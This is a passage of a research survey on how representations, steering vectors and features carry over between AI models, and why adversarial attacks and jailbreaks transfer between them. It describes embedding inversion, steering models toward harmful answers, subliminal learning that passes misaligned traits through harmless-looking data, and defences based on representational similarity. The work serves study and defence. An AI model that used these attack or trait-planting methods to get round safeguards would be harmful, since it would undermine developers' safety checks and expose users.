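An attacker needs many embeddings. For one pair of models, vec2vec found the right passage 81% of the time with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. Dar needed about 26,000 from each model. In both studies, the two sets of training texts came from the same collection. An attacker could only approximate this by guessing what kind of documents the database holds. Even so, it would be unwise to treat embeddings as anonymous just because the model is secret.

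### Moving a concept direction

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the model's average activation on one set of texts, such as sad ones, from its average on a contrasting set, such as happy ones.

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors for eleven concepts between versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 with seven or eight billion weights. For each pair, they recorded both models' activations on the same texts and fitted a linear map $T$ between them by least squares. The converted vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to none of the test requests without steering, and to 96% of them with either its own vector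 or one converted from Qwen2.

These results look like strong evidence of shared concepts, but they may be close to guaranteed. In this test, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same contrasting texts that define the concept. Let $X_s$ and $X_t$ be the tables of source and target activations on those texts. The source's steering vector is $c^\top X_s$, where $c$ gives each text a positive or negative weight according to its side of the contrast. If the map fits the texts exactly, so that $X_sT = X_t$, then

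$$(c^\top X_s)\,T = c^\top X_t.$$

The right-hand side is the target's own steering vector. An exact fit is normally possible when the number of texts is no larger than the number of units in the source model, and these models have thousands of units. The map would then return the target's own vector even if the two models had nothing in common. Some of the results look very much like what an exact fit would produce. On questions about survival instinct, Llama 2 gave the relevant answer a probability of 60.00% with its own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% with the two converted vectors.

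The more informative test used a map fitted on texts about a different concept. The average share of harmful answers across the six source-target pairs fell from 94% to 51%, with individual pairs ranging from 32% to 94%. The unsteered models gave at most 4% harmful answers, so a good deal of the effect remained. The models seem to share structure beyond the texts used for fitting, but much less than the first result suggests.

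The researchers' controls also show how a useless vector can appear to work. On questions with two possible answers, vectors converted by a random map pushed most results towards 50%, so a rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of steering. With a map from an unrelated concept, Llama 2's score on coordinating with other AI systems rose from 30% to about 80%, which the effect of a random map would not explain.

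Several other studies moved directions between models of different sizes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) used a linear map plus a constant shift to move steering vectors from small language models to large ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) did the same for vectors that change the language of a reply, moving them from a Gemma 2 model with two billion weights to one with nine billion. It also moved probes between two small Pythia models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map on the vectors that models use to score each possible next word, and used it to move steering vectors that reduce toxic text. Because this map is fitted without the texts that define the concept, it avoids the circularity above. But models from one family, such as the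 two Gemma models, tend to share training data and a vocabulary, so transfers within a family are weaker evidence of a common solution than transfers between families.

### When a rotation is enough

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran a stricter test across model families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They calculated these directions by averaging derivatives of the model's final layer over many passages. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to convert the directions of 300 other words. Directions converted by the rotation had 92% of the steering effect of those converted by a linear map that could also stretch the space.

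This is stronger evidence than a good linear fit, because a rotation is too constrained to easily produce spurious agreement on words outside the fitting set. A rotation is also practical, because the same rule converts both probes and added vectors. When the models have different widths, however, it covers only the part of the space that it can match between them. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports a similar result for two separately trained embedding spaces, where an unconstrained linear map did at most marginally better than a rotation.

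Part of the agreement comes from the models' final step, which scores each word by comparing the last layer with a vector for that word. Murphy and Brostow found an average chance-corrected CKA of 0.64 between models using these word vectors alone, and 0.78 when they traced the words' effects back to a late layer. Shuffling the words reduced it to about 0.002. The layers in between therefore add some agreement, but most of it is already present in the similarities between the word vectors.

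The rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which handles both text and images, and added it to that model's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. Because Qwen3-VL had learned from paired images and text, they repeated the experiment with image classifiers that had never seen text. A rotation fitted on nearly 600 category names let them use the language model's directions to steer the classifiers towards categories that were not used in the fitting.

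The classifiers had still learned from labels that people attached to photographs, so human categories shaped them too. The experiments also move representations of whole objects, such as dogs and elephants, so their results are compatible with the weaker agreement between vision and language models in how they arrange finer details.

### Whether the same features reappear

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate "feature", which researchers interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it.

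If these features were the model's true building blocks, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random initialisation. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. The popular TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each input, was less stable than an older design that penalises total activity.

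Later estimates vary widely. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1–3.9% of features matched across runs, in models that included Gemma 3 and Llama. It counted a match only if each feature was the other's closest counterpart and the cosine between them was at least 0.7. The three studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so they don't establish a single recurrence rate.

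Two autoencoders can find the same information even when few of their features match. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets span the same plane, but every direction is at least 60 degrees from any in the other set, so the highest cosine is 0.5 and none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

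The features that don't reappear also seem to matter less. In the GPT-2 experiments, they were active less often and tended to respond to particular words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even among features that were active equally often.

There is less evidence for transfer between different models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that probes and steering vectors transferred without additional training, but whole autoencoders did not. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models have different features. If two autoencoders can learn different features from the same model, then autoencoders trained on two separate models would differ somewhat even if the models were identical.

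### A trait that depends on the starting weights

Some of what a model encodes is specific to its own history. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a student model trains on number sequences generated by a teacher model that prefers owls. The sequences contain no references to owls, but the student comes to prefer owls too. The same process can pass on misaligned behaviour through data that looks harmless.

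According to the researchers' summary on the Alignment Forum, the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. The numbers must therefore carry information that has this effect only on a model with the right starting weights. A message about owls that any capable model could read should also affect a student with a different base.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's by a small amount $u$. Let $G(x)$ be the table of derivatives that gives the change in the output on input $x$ for a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $G(x)u$. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

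$$\Delta\theta \propto G(x)^\top G(x)\,u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u^\top \Delta\theta \propto \lVert G(x)u \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, and normally moves towards it, even if $x$ has nothing to do with the trait. For instance, raising one weight might strengthen a model's preference for owls and also make it choose the number 7 slightly more often. Training a student with the same starting weights to choose 7 more often will raise that weight, and so strengthen its preference for owls too. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect how often it chooses 7 may have no effect on its preference for owls.

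Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind and demonstrated it with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student never saw a digit in training and learned only to imitate some extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. It still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, provided it had started from the teacher's initial weights. The calculation covers only small changes, however, and in the owl experiments the teacher could get its preference from a prompt instead of fine-tuning. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism in language models remains unclear, and the traits in the version published in *Nature* in 2026 were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees.

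The cause is also in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. If that is right, the effect depends on how developers train the student as well as on its initial weights. But LoRA alone would not explain why the teacher and student need a common base model.

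Subliminal learning is compatible with the successful transfers above because those experiments measure something different. They compare how models represent inputs, or how a change in activations affects the output, while subliminal learning depends on how training on one input changes the output on another. Reordering the student's units before training would change its coordinates, but the student would still acquire the trait, because reordering changes neither its outputs nor the side effects of its training. Different base models must therefore differ in more than the order of their units.

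### What travels and what stays behind

Content transfers best between models when many inputs and outputs depend on it. Almost any text model has to represent what a passage is about, which words can replace one another and whether a message is friendly or hostile. Models trained on different data still tend to encode these things similarly, and a map fitted on general text can often transfer them. Finer distinctions and rarely active features transfer less reliably, probably because they have little effect on the training loss.

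Accidental connections, such as one between owls and numbers, seem to pass only between models with a common starting point. The same seems true of the coordinate system, which is why the models built on BERT needed no conversion. A safety team could therefore reasonably expect a probe for a common property, such as hostile language, to work in a new model after conversion, but it would still have to test the probe there. It has much less reason to expect this of a probe for a quirk that one model picked up in fine-tuning. If a team trains a model on text from another with the same base, an unwanted trait may still pass to the new model even after the team removes every visible trace of it from the text.

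## Why attacks transfer between models

A probe or a steering vector usually needs conversion before it works in another model, but an attack often doesn't. If an attacker alters a photograph until one image classifier mislabels it, a classifier of a different design may mislabel it too. A jailbreak that works on one language model sometimes also works on another. The attacker develops the attack on one model, called the source, and then uses it on another, called the target.

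An attack on the input can transfer between models with quite different representations, as long as both respond similarly to the altered input. Transfer alone therefore doesn't prove that the source and the target represent inputs in the same way.

### Fragile features

According to Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Szegedy and colleagues first examined this kind of transfer in 2014. They found that changes too small for people to notice could mislead accurate image networks, and that the same changes also misled networks with different architectures and training data. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because the change lines up closely with a model's weights. They had tested this on datasets of small images, but in 2017 Liu and colleagues found that it did not hold for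 networks trained on ImageNet.

Another explanation is that networks rely on the same fragile features. A feature is fragile if it predicts the right answer on ordinary inputs but a tiny change to the input can reverse its prediction. Suppose cat and dog pictures have 10,000 pixels each, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than the overall mean in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures, but it also varies randomly and independently by about 0.1. A single pixel is therefore almost useless for telling cats from dogs, but the average over all the pixels varies by only $0.1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.001$, so it separates them almost perfectly.

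Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.015, which few people would notice, moves the average from 0.01 above the mean to 0.005 below it, well into the range for dogs. Every network that relies on average brightness will mistake the cat for a dog, however it stores that average. A network that relies on the animal's outline will not, even if it gives the same answers as the others on ordinary pictures.

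On this account, transfer depends on which features the training data contain and which of them each network learns. This also explains why transfer can fail. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that trace failures to brittle features in the source and target networks, or to weak correlation between the two networks' features.

### Changing the input or the representation

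Altered images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two studies from 2024 failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. To explain this difference, Gupta and colleagues proposed that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on the internal representation generally can't unless the two models' representations are aligned.

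Their proof compares two networks that compute the same function. Network A represents an input $x$ as a vector $h(x)$ with $H$ units and outputs the weighted sum $f_A(x) = w^\top h(x)$. Network B represents the input as $Q^{-1}h(x)$, an invertible linear remapping of A's representation. Its output weights, $Q^\top w$, undo the remapping, so $f_B(x) = f_A(x)$ for every input.

The two functions agree on every input, so if an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, both outputs change by the same amount. The attack transfers perfectly, whatever $Q$ is.

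Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation. A's output changes by $w^\top\delta$. If the attacker adds the same vector to B's representation, B's output changes by

$$(Q^\top w)^\top \delta = w^\top Q\,\delta.$$

The two changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if $w^\top Q = w^\top$, which an arbitrary remapping will not satisfy. For example, if A represents an input as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while B represents it as (1, 3) and outputs the second, both output 3. Subtracting 4 from the first number in each representation changes A's output to −1 but leaves B's at 3.

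Gupta and colleagues also worked out how much harm carries over when $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. For a fixed length, the vector that changes A's output most points along $w$. The share of its effect that carries over to B is

$$R = \frac{w^\top Q w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the attack is as likely to push B's output the wrong way as the right way. Its average size is about

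$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

or 0.012 for $H = 4096$, a common width for language models. The attack therefore typically keeps about 1% of its strength. Gupta and colleagues also bound the probability that the size of $R$ reaches a value $t$ by $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$. At this width, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the strength is below three in a billion.

The two networks can still have similar representations despite this result. If $Q$ is a rotation, all distances agree and their CKA is exactly 1. The attack fails because the networks use different coordinates, and replacing $\delta$ with $Q^{-1}\delta$ would restore its full effect on B. Steering vectors needed conversion in the previous section for the same reason. "Alignment" in this argument therefore means sharing coordinates, which is stricter than having the same geometry.

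### Functions that are only roughly the same

Separately trained networks never compute exactly the same function, so the proof leaves open why input attacks transfer between real ones. For a small change to the input, the output of network B changes by roughly

$$\nabla f_B(x)^\top \delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla f_B(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each number in the input. An attack on A moves the input along A's gradient, or in a related direction. How well it works on B therefore depends on the angle between the two gradients. Earlier work cited by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that attacks are more likely to transfer when the models' gradients point in similar directions.

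Two image networks can have similar gradients even if their internal coordinates have nothing in common, because both gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels. Remapping a hidden layer and compensating in the next one does not change the gradient with respect to the input. But if the two gradients pointed in random directions, the cosine between them would average only about 0.002 in absolute value for a 224 by 224 colour image. Something else has to make networks respond to the same pixels in the same way, and shared features in the data could do that.

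For input attacks to transfer, the models need to compute a similar function on the altered inputs as well as on ordinary ones. The brightness network and the outline network above agree on every normal picture but respond quite differently to the darkened one.

### Three tests of the distinction

Gupta and colleagues tested their proposal first on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random initialisations. All ten were about 95% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten categories. They looked for a single change, to either the pixels or the activations of a hidden layer, that would make the network classify pictures from one category as another.

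Attacks on the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were developed on, or slightly worse. Attacks on hidden layers worked on the classifiers they were developed on but rarely on the others, even when the researchers had used several networks at once to develop them. Attacks on the first layer tested did sometimes transfer a little, though, perhaps because the representations had not yet diverged much so close to the input.

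Their second test used eight language models in three groups, with all the models in a group having the same width. The representation attack fed a set of vectors directly into the model in place of words. It made the source model's answers more harmful, though by very different amounts from run to run, and had almost no effect on the other models in the group. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues relied on an earlier study in which text attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. The contrast therefore comes from different models and methods, and they acknowledge that their attack's instability limits what they can conclude.

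Attacks on the representation did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, for 13 versions in all. Many attacks worked as well on the other versions as on the version they were designed for. The average cosine similarity between two versions' vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Like the text-embedding models built on BERT, these versions had kept the coordinates of the model they started from.

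CKA separated the two cases less clearly. It was above 0.99 for every pair of fine-tuned versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. A high score is weak evidence of similarity here because the researchers used only 100 texts, and wide models can score high by chance on so few inputs.

For the third test, Gupta and colleagues returned to vision-language models, using 16 that each join a vision network to a language model. A projector converts the vision network's output into vectors that the language model can process. The researchers developed text jailbreaks on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success varied from 0 to 100% and seemed higher when the source and target had the same underlying language model. The choice of vision network made little or no difference.

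Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between models of this kind because an image reaches the language model only as vectors from the projector, and so works more like a change to the representation. In the models they could compare, the projectors produced dissimilar vectors for the same pictures. When the researchers attacked those vectors directly, without the vision network and the projector, the attacks did transfer. This is unsurprising for models with the same underlying language model, since the vectors are an input in coordinates that both models share.

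Their explanation is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. An image is an input to the whole system, so if two systems computed the same function of images and text, every image attack would transfer between them, even if their projectors differed. The failures therefore show that these systems respond differently to altered images, and the projector may be the reason. Gupta and colleagues also cite studies in which image attacks did transfer. Those attacks made more meaningful changes to the picture or had a narrower aim than a jailbreak that works for any request.

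### Jailbreaks and similarity between language models

If input attacks need only a shared function, similarity between representations should not be necessary for a text jailbreak to transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, nevertheless found that it helps to predict transfer. (Their paper has also appeared as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.)

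The study covered 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Each model answered 10,329 adversarial prompts ten times, for a total of about two million answers. The prompts applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

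For nearly one prompt in five, the scores for the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1, so testing each prompt only once could have made the same jailbreak look useless or completely effective. Angell and colleagues also found that weaker judges often counted harmless answers as successful jailbreaks because the model had not refused.

For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on the source predicted whether it would work on the target, meaning that at least one of the target's ten answers would score 0.5 or more. The measure is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had scored higher on the source than one that didn't. It is 0.5 if the source's scores predict no better than chance and 1 if they predict perfectly. They averaged the two directions, so their 380 pairs are 190 distinct combinations.

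The study measured representational similarity by neighbour overlap on 10,000 harmless instructions. With harmful requests, two models might have looked alike only because both had learned to refuse them.

Highly similar pairs of models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer seemed more closely related when both models had at least 14 billion weights. But only six models were that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are successive Llama releases with 70 billion weights. Angell and colleagues measured similarity 80% of the way through each model because similarity at that layer predicted transfer best, so the relation may be somewhat weaker in models they did not use to choose the layer.

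In further experiments on three pairs of models, making the source and target models' representations more similar also increased transfer. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in representations that the models share. But the training that made the representations more similar could also have made the outputs more similar, so these experiments can't separate the two possible causes.

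### Similarity as a stand-in for shared function

The results of both groups are compatible if models with similar representations also tend to behave similarly. Shared training data and distillation should make both models' representations and their responses to unusual prompts more alike. Representational similarity would then predict transfer even if the attack depended only on the responses.

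This would explain why some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, since models can respond alike even when their internal representations differ. It is also consistent with the finding that no highly similar pairs showed weak transfer. Similar representations do not guarantee similar outputs, so such pairs could exist in principle, but Angell and colleagues measured similarity near the end of each model, where few layers remain that could make the outputs differ.

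*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that similar representations do not directly cause attacks to transfer. It compared CKA on harmful requests with the success of transferred jailbreaks, using 13 models in three groups after leaving out some outliers. The rank correlation was 0.91 within groups but −0.34 between groups, so more similar pairs from different groups tended to have somewhat less transfer. Three other similarity measures also gave positive correlations within groups and negative ones between them. If similar representations were enough to make attacks transfer, the correlation should not turn negative between groups.

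This doesn't directly contradict Angell and colleagues, who used neighbour overlap, harmless prompts and a wide range of jailbreaks, while Wertheizer and colleagues used one kind of automatically generated attack. CKA also has the problem with width that Gröger and colleagues identified. But Angell and colleagues' main comparison combines pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, so the same-family pairs could account for much of their trend.

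Other evidence also makes it plausible that similarity and the transfer of attacks have a common cause. Wertheizer and colleagues report that Li, Vu and colleagues, whose experiments on small models were described earlier, found that overlap in training data increases both.

Wertheizer and colleagues then based a defence on similarity. They trained five language models to represent harmful requests differently from another, fixed model. After this training, transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. For Mistral, the most vulnerable of the five, the rate fell from 36% to about 1%. The defence also made many direct attacks on the protected models less successful, though some that rephrased the request in a different setting still worked fairly often.

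They take this as evidence that attacks transfer through shared geometry, but one of their own control experiments weakens that interpretation. When they trained Mistral without the part of the defence that pushes representations apart, transferred attacks stopped working altogether, even though CKA with the fixed model on harmful requests was 0.58, compared with 0.28 under the full defence. Some of the defence's other parts are therefore enough to stop the transfer. The full defence also works, and it raised the rate of needless refusals by 4 percentage points, compared with 32 for the version without that part.

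None of these studies compared pairs of models whose outputs agree equally often on altered inputs but whose representations differ in similarity. That would be a better test because it would show whether similarity helps predict transfer beyond what output agreement predicts.

### Similarity between image networks

The evidence from image networks is no clearer. Klause and Bunzel compared many convolutional networks and found an average CKA similarity of 0.45, with every pair between 0.32 and 0.57. The success of some transferred attacks varied widely even though these scores varied little. A statistical model could predict success with more than 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack, but its results changed with the subset of data, and the researchers did not claim a general rule.

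*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which tested models that classify images as real or fake, also found that transfer depends on the particular source and target. For one attack, the most important factor was whether the two models were built on the same base network. For another, shared pretraining and training data had more influence. Two models can therefore share the similarity that one attack exploits but lack the one that another attack needs.

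### Robust training and shared weaknesses

Some developers train image networks on altered images so that small changes no longer mislead them. This should teach the networks to ignore fragile features. If fragile features were the only reason attacks transfer, attacks designed against these networks should transfer poorly to others.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They prepared 36 architectures in a standard and a robust version, and used eight of the resulting networks as sources and sixteen as targets. The table shows how accurate the targets were on 2,000 altered photographs, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer:

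| Source | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13% | 27% |
| Standard | 48% | 33% |

Attacks created using robust networks did more damage to both kinds of target, and this held across convolutional networks and transformers. Each column uses the same targets, so comparing sources within a column is fair. Comparing the two columns is less reliable because robust networks often make more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

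The fragile-features account can partly explain this. Robust networks do not use the features that attacks on standard networks exploit, so those attacks have little effect on them. An attack on a robust network has to disturb less fragile features, such as an object's shape, which standard networks probably use too. But to explain this, the account has to include all the features that networks share, not only the fragile ones.

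The size of the permitted change also complicates the evidence. Awad and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, a common limit in this research. Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large may damage the picture, so networks could fail together without sharing any particular weakness. When they reduced the limit to 4 steps, the average transfer of the strongest attack they tested on standard networks fell from 72% to 14%. They also counted only images that every network had classified correctly before the attack.

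Under this stricter test, sharing an architecture did not ensure transfer. A simple attack made on a standard ResNet-50 network misled that network every time, but misled a robust version of the same design only 0.4% of the time. Attacks made on the robust version misled the standard one 5.6% of the time. Transfer depended more on what the networks had learned to be sensitive to than on their shared design.

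Wang and colleagues also compared four robust networks with different architectures. Attacks transferred between them succeeded about 6% of the time on average, but even direct attacks succeeded only 14–42% of the time. Depending on the pair, transferred attacks succeeded between a tenth and a third as often as direct attacks on the target. When the same simple attack was transferred from the standard ResNet-50, it misled other standard networks less than 3% of the time.

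They then mapped which pixels each network was most sensitive to. In standard networks, the maps were noisy and had little in common. In robust networks, the sensitive pixels were concentrated in meaningful parts of the picture and overlapped more, even between different architectures. This supports the idea that robust training leads networks to rely on the same features.

Transfer was much higher between purifiers, programs that try to remove an attack from a picture before it reaches a classifier. With the 4-step limit, an attack made on one purifier defeated others 80% of the time on average. But all the purifiers in these tests fed the same standard classifier, so the systems shared a large part of their function by design. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, because attacks made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

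### Whether one best solution would have fewer weaknesses

If premises 3 and 4 are right and capable models approach one best solution to their task, they might all share its weaknesses, or the solution might be good enough to have few. The training loss alone doesn't determine which, because it depends only on inputs in the training data, and these almost never include deliberately altered pictures. Two networks can both reach the lowest possible loss and still respond differently to such pictures.

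If fragile features help prediction, a network that does as well as possible on ordinary inputs should use them. In the cats-and-dogs example, a network that ignored average brightness would lose a nearly perfect clue. Models that approached this optimum would become more accurate. They would also all be open to the same attack, so convergence would make transfer easier without making the models safer.

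A loss that also penalises mistakes on slightly altered pictures could have a different optimum, because the best network would have to stop using the fragile clue. That network should have fewer weaknesses, but networks that approach this optimum should share more of those that remain. The results for robust networks roughly fit this prediction. Direct attacks succeeded less often on them than on standard networks, and a larger share of the successful attacks seemed to transfer.

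This suggests that a stricter task narrows the range of solutions, but it is weak evidence that there is only one. Even between robust networks, attacks lost most of their success when transferred. The four networks also came from different research projects, so their training differed in more than the objective. Some of the shared mistakes may not be weaknesses, since a person might also change their answer if an alteration made a dog look more like a cat.

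On the Platonic reading, models should eventually have few weaknesses. A model that had recovered the events behind a photograph of a dog should still recognise the dog after a change too small to affect what the photograph shows. Current networks often fail to do this, and many fail on the same pictures. They evidently share something besides an accurate representation of the world, and attacks can exploit it.

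Shared weaknesses also undermine some defences. Choosing at random among several models, for example, gives little protection if one altered input misleads them all. Angell and colleagues recommend separate safeguards that check a language model's output, because the model's own safety training may fail. Such a safeguard helps only to the extent that it stops attacks that succeed against the model, and developers would have to test this directly. A low representational similarity score between the model and the safeguard would not show that the safeguard stops these attacks. One failed transfer would not show it either, because the safeguard may still be vulnerable to attacks made on a different model.

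## Predicting one model's behaviour from another's

Test results from one model may not hold for an untested model with similar representations, depending on what else the two have in common. Two models might represent inputs in similar ways, make the same mistakes, or tend to act in the same ways, but evidence of one of these similarities is only weak evidence of the others.

### Shared concepts and shared blind spots

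Optimists argue that capable models share concepts, so findings about one model's concepts will apply to others. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further with his natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that the physical world has natural summaries, that many kinds of learners will find roughly the same ones, and that these match concepts people already use.

Under Wentworth's definition, you can work out such a summary from any one part of a system, and once you know it, the parts are roughly independent of one another. The temperature of a well-stirred tank of water is an example. You can measure it anywhere in the tank, and once you know it, a reading at one end hardly helps you predict small variations at the other. If human values have natural summaries too, a capable model might learn a usable concept of them without anyone building it in.

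Some evidence suggests that models share human concepts. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova (2025) asked 63 people to judge the similarity of 100 photographs and, separately, of 100 captions. The two sets of judgements largely agreed. Networks trained to turn images into a language model's embeddings explained the judgements better than networks trained to sort images into categories. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably pick up human concepts even if other kinds of learner would not.

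The argument for concern also relies on models being alike. Models that share concepts may share blind spots too, which would make one model a poor check on another.

### More alike on the problems they fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 16 models 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Fourteen of the models had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, and the other two had about 70 billion. For each problem, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the input and noted whether the model answered correctly. The main results are averages over the 91 pairs of smaller models:

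| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 |

The models were more alike on hard problems, which most of them failed, than on easy ones. If models became similar by getting things right, one would expect the opposite. The gap was about the same when the researchers added the two largest models, with similarity of 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. It was large for science and misconceptions, almost zero for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed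 this explanation after seeing the result and say that it needs a separate test.

The decision point is the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Similarity fell by more than 0.40 after this point in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict whether one model's answers were correct, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed. That test was limited because there were only five problems that all 14 models had solved. With a larger set of problems, 5.5% of answers changed. They infer that models share information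 about correctness but hardly use it.

### What the scores can support

These CKA scores are not corrected for chance. Each difficulty group has only about 200 problems, while the models' layers have thousands of units. The rough formula given earlier for unrelated noise, $d/(n+d)$, gives a score of about 0.91 for 200 inputs and 2,000 units. The chance level for real activations is lower, but it could still account for much of the 0.83 and 0.90 scores. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same problem when comparing image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures barely changed the uncorrected CKA.

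Chance could help explain why mathematics was the exception. If the activations vary along about 200 directions, the chance level is about 0.83 for a group of 40 problems but only 0.67 for a group of 100. If the models also found most science problems easy and most mathematics problems hard, the smaller group would be the hard problems in science and the easy problems in mathematics. Chance alone would then push the scores in the directions Usama and Chang observed. Correcting each group's score for chance separately would test this.

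Neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), so the overall result does not depend only on CKA. Both figures are far above chance. But the hard and easy groups may contain different proportions of the four subjects, which could affect both CKA and neighbour overlap.

Neighbour overlap also supports the surprising result that untrained networks agree more than trained ones (0.592 compared with 0.435). Untrained networks can agree because they respond to the same surface features of a text, such as its length and repeated words. The problems also came from four benchmarks with different formats, so a network could group them without understanding any of them. Training may replace some of this superficial agreement with more useful distinctions, so the lower score doesn't prove that learning makes models less alike in every way. But because untrained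 networks can agree this much, researchers should compare trained models with them before attributing similarity to learning.

The drop after the decision point is large, but it may not reflect different reasoning. A model's late layers prepare its next word, so models that begin their answers with different words could differ in those layers even if they had reasoned alike. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

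The probe's result is even weaker. Its advantage of about three percentage points could come from recognising which benchmark a problem belongs to, if the models did better on some benchmarks than on others. Removing the probe's directions changed few answers, which is unsurprising because a model can solve a problem without an internal forecast of whether it will succeed.

The study is therefore weak evidence that models reason differently. It is better evidence that similar representations don't indicate a correct answer, because the models had highly similar representations of problems that most of them got wrong.

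### When models give the same wrong answer

Researchers can also look for shared blind spots by comparing models' mistakes, which doesn't require access to their activations. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

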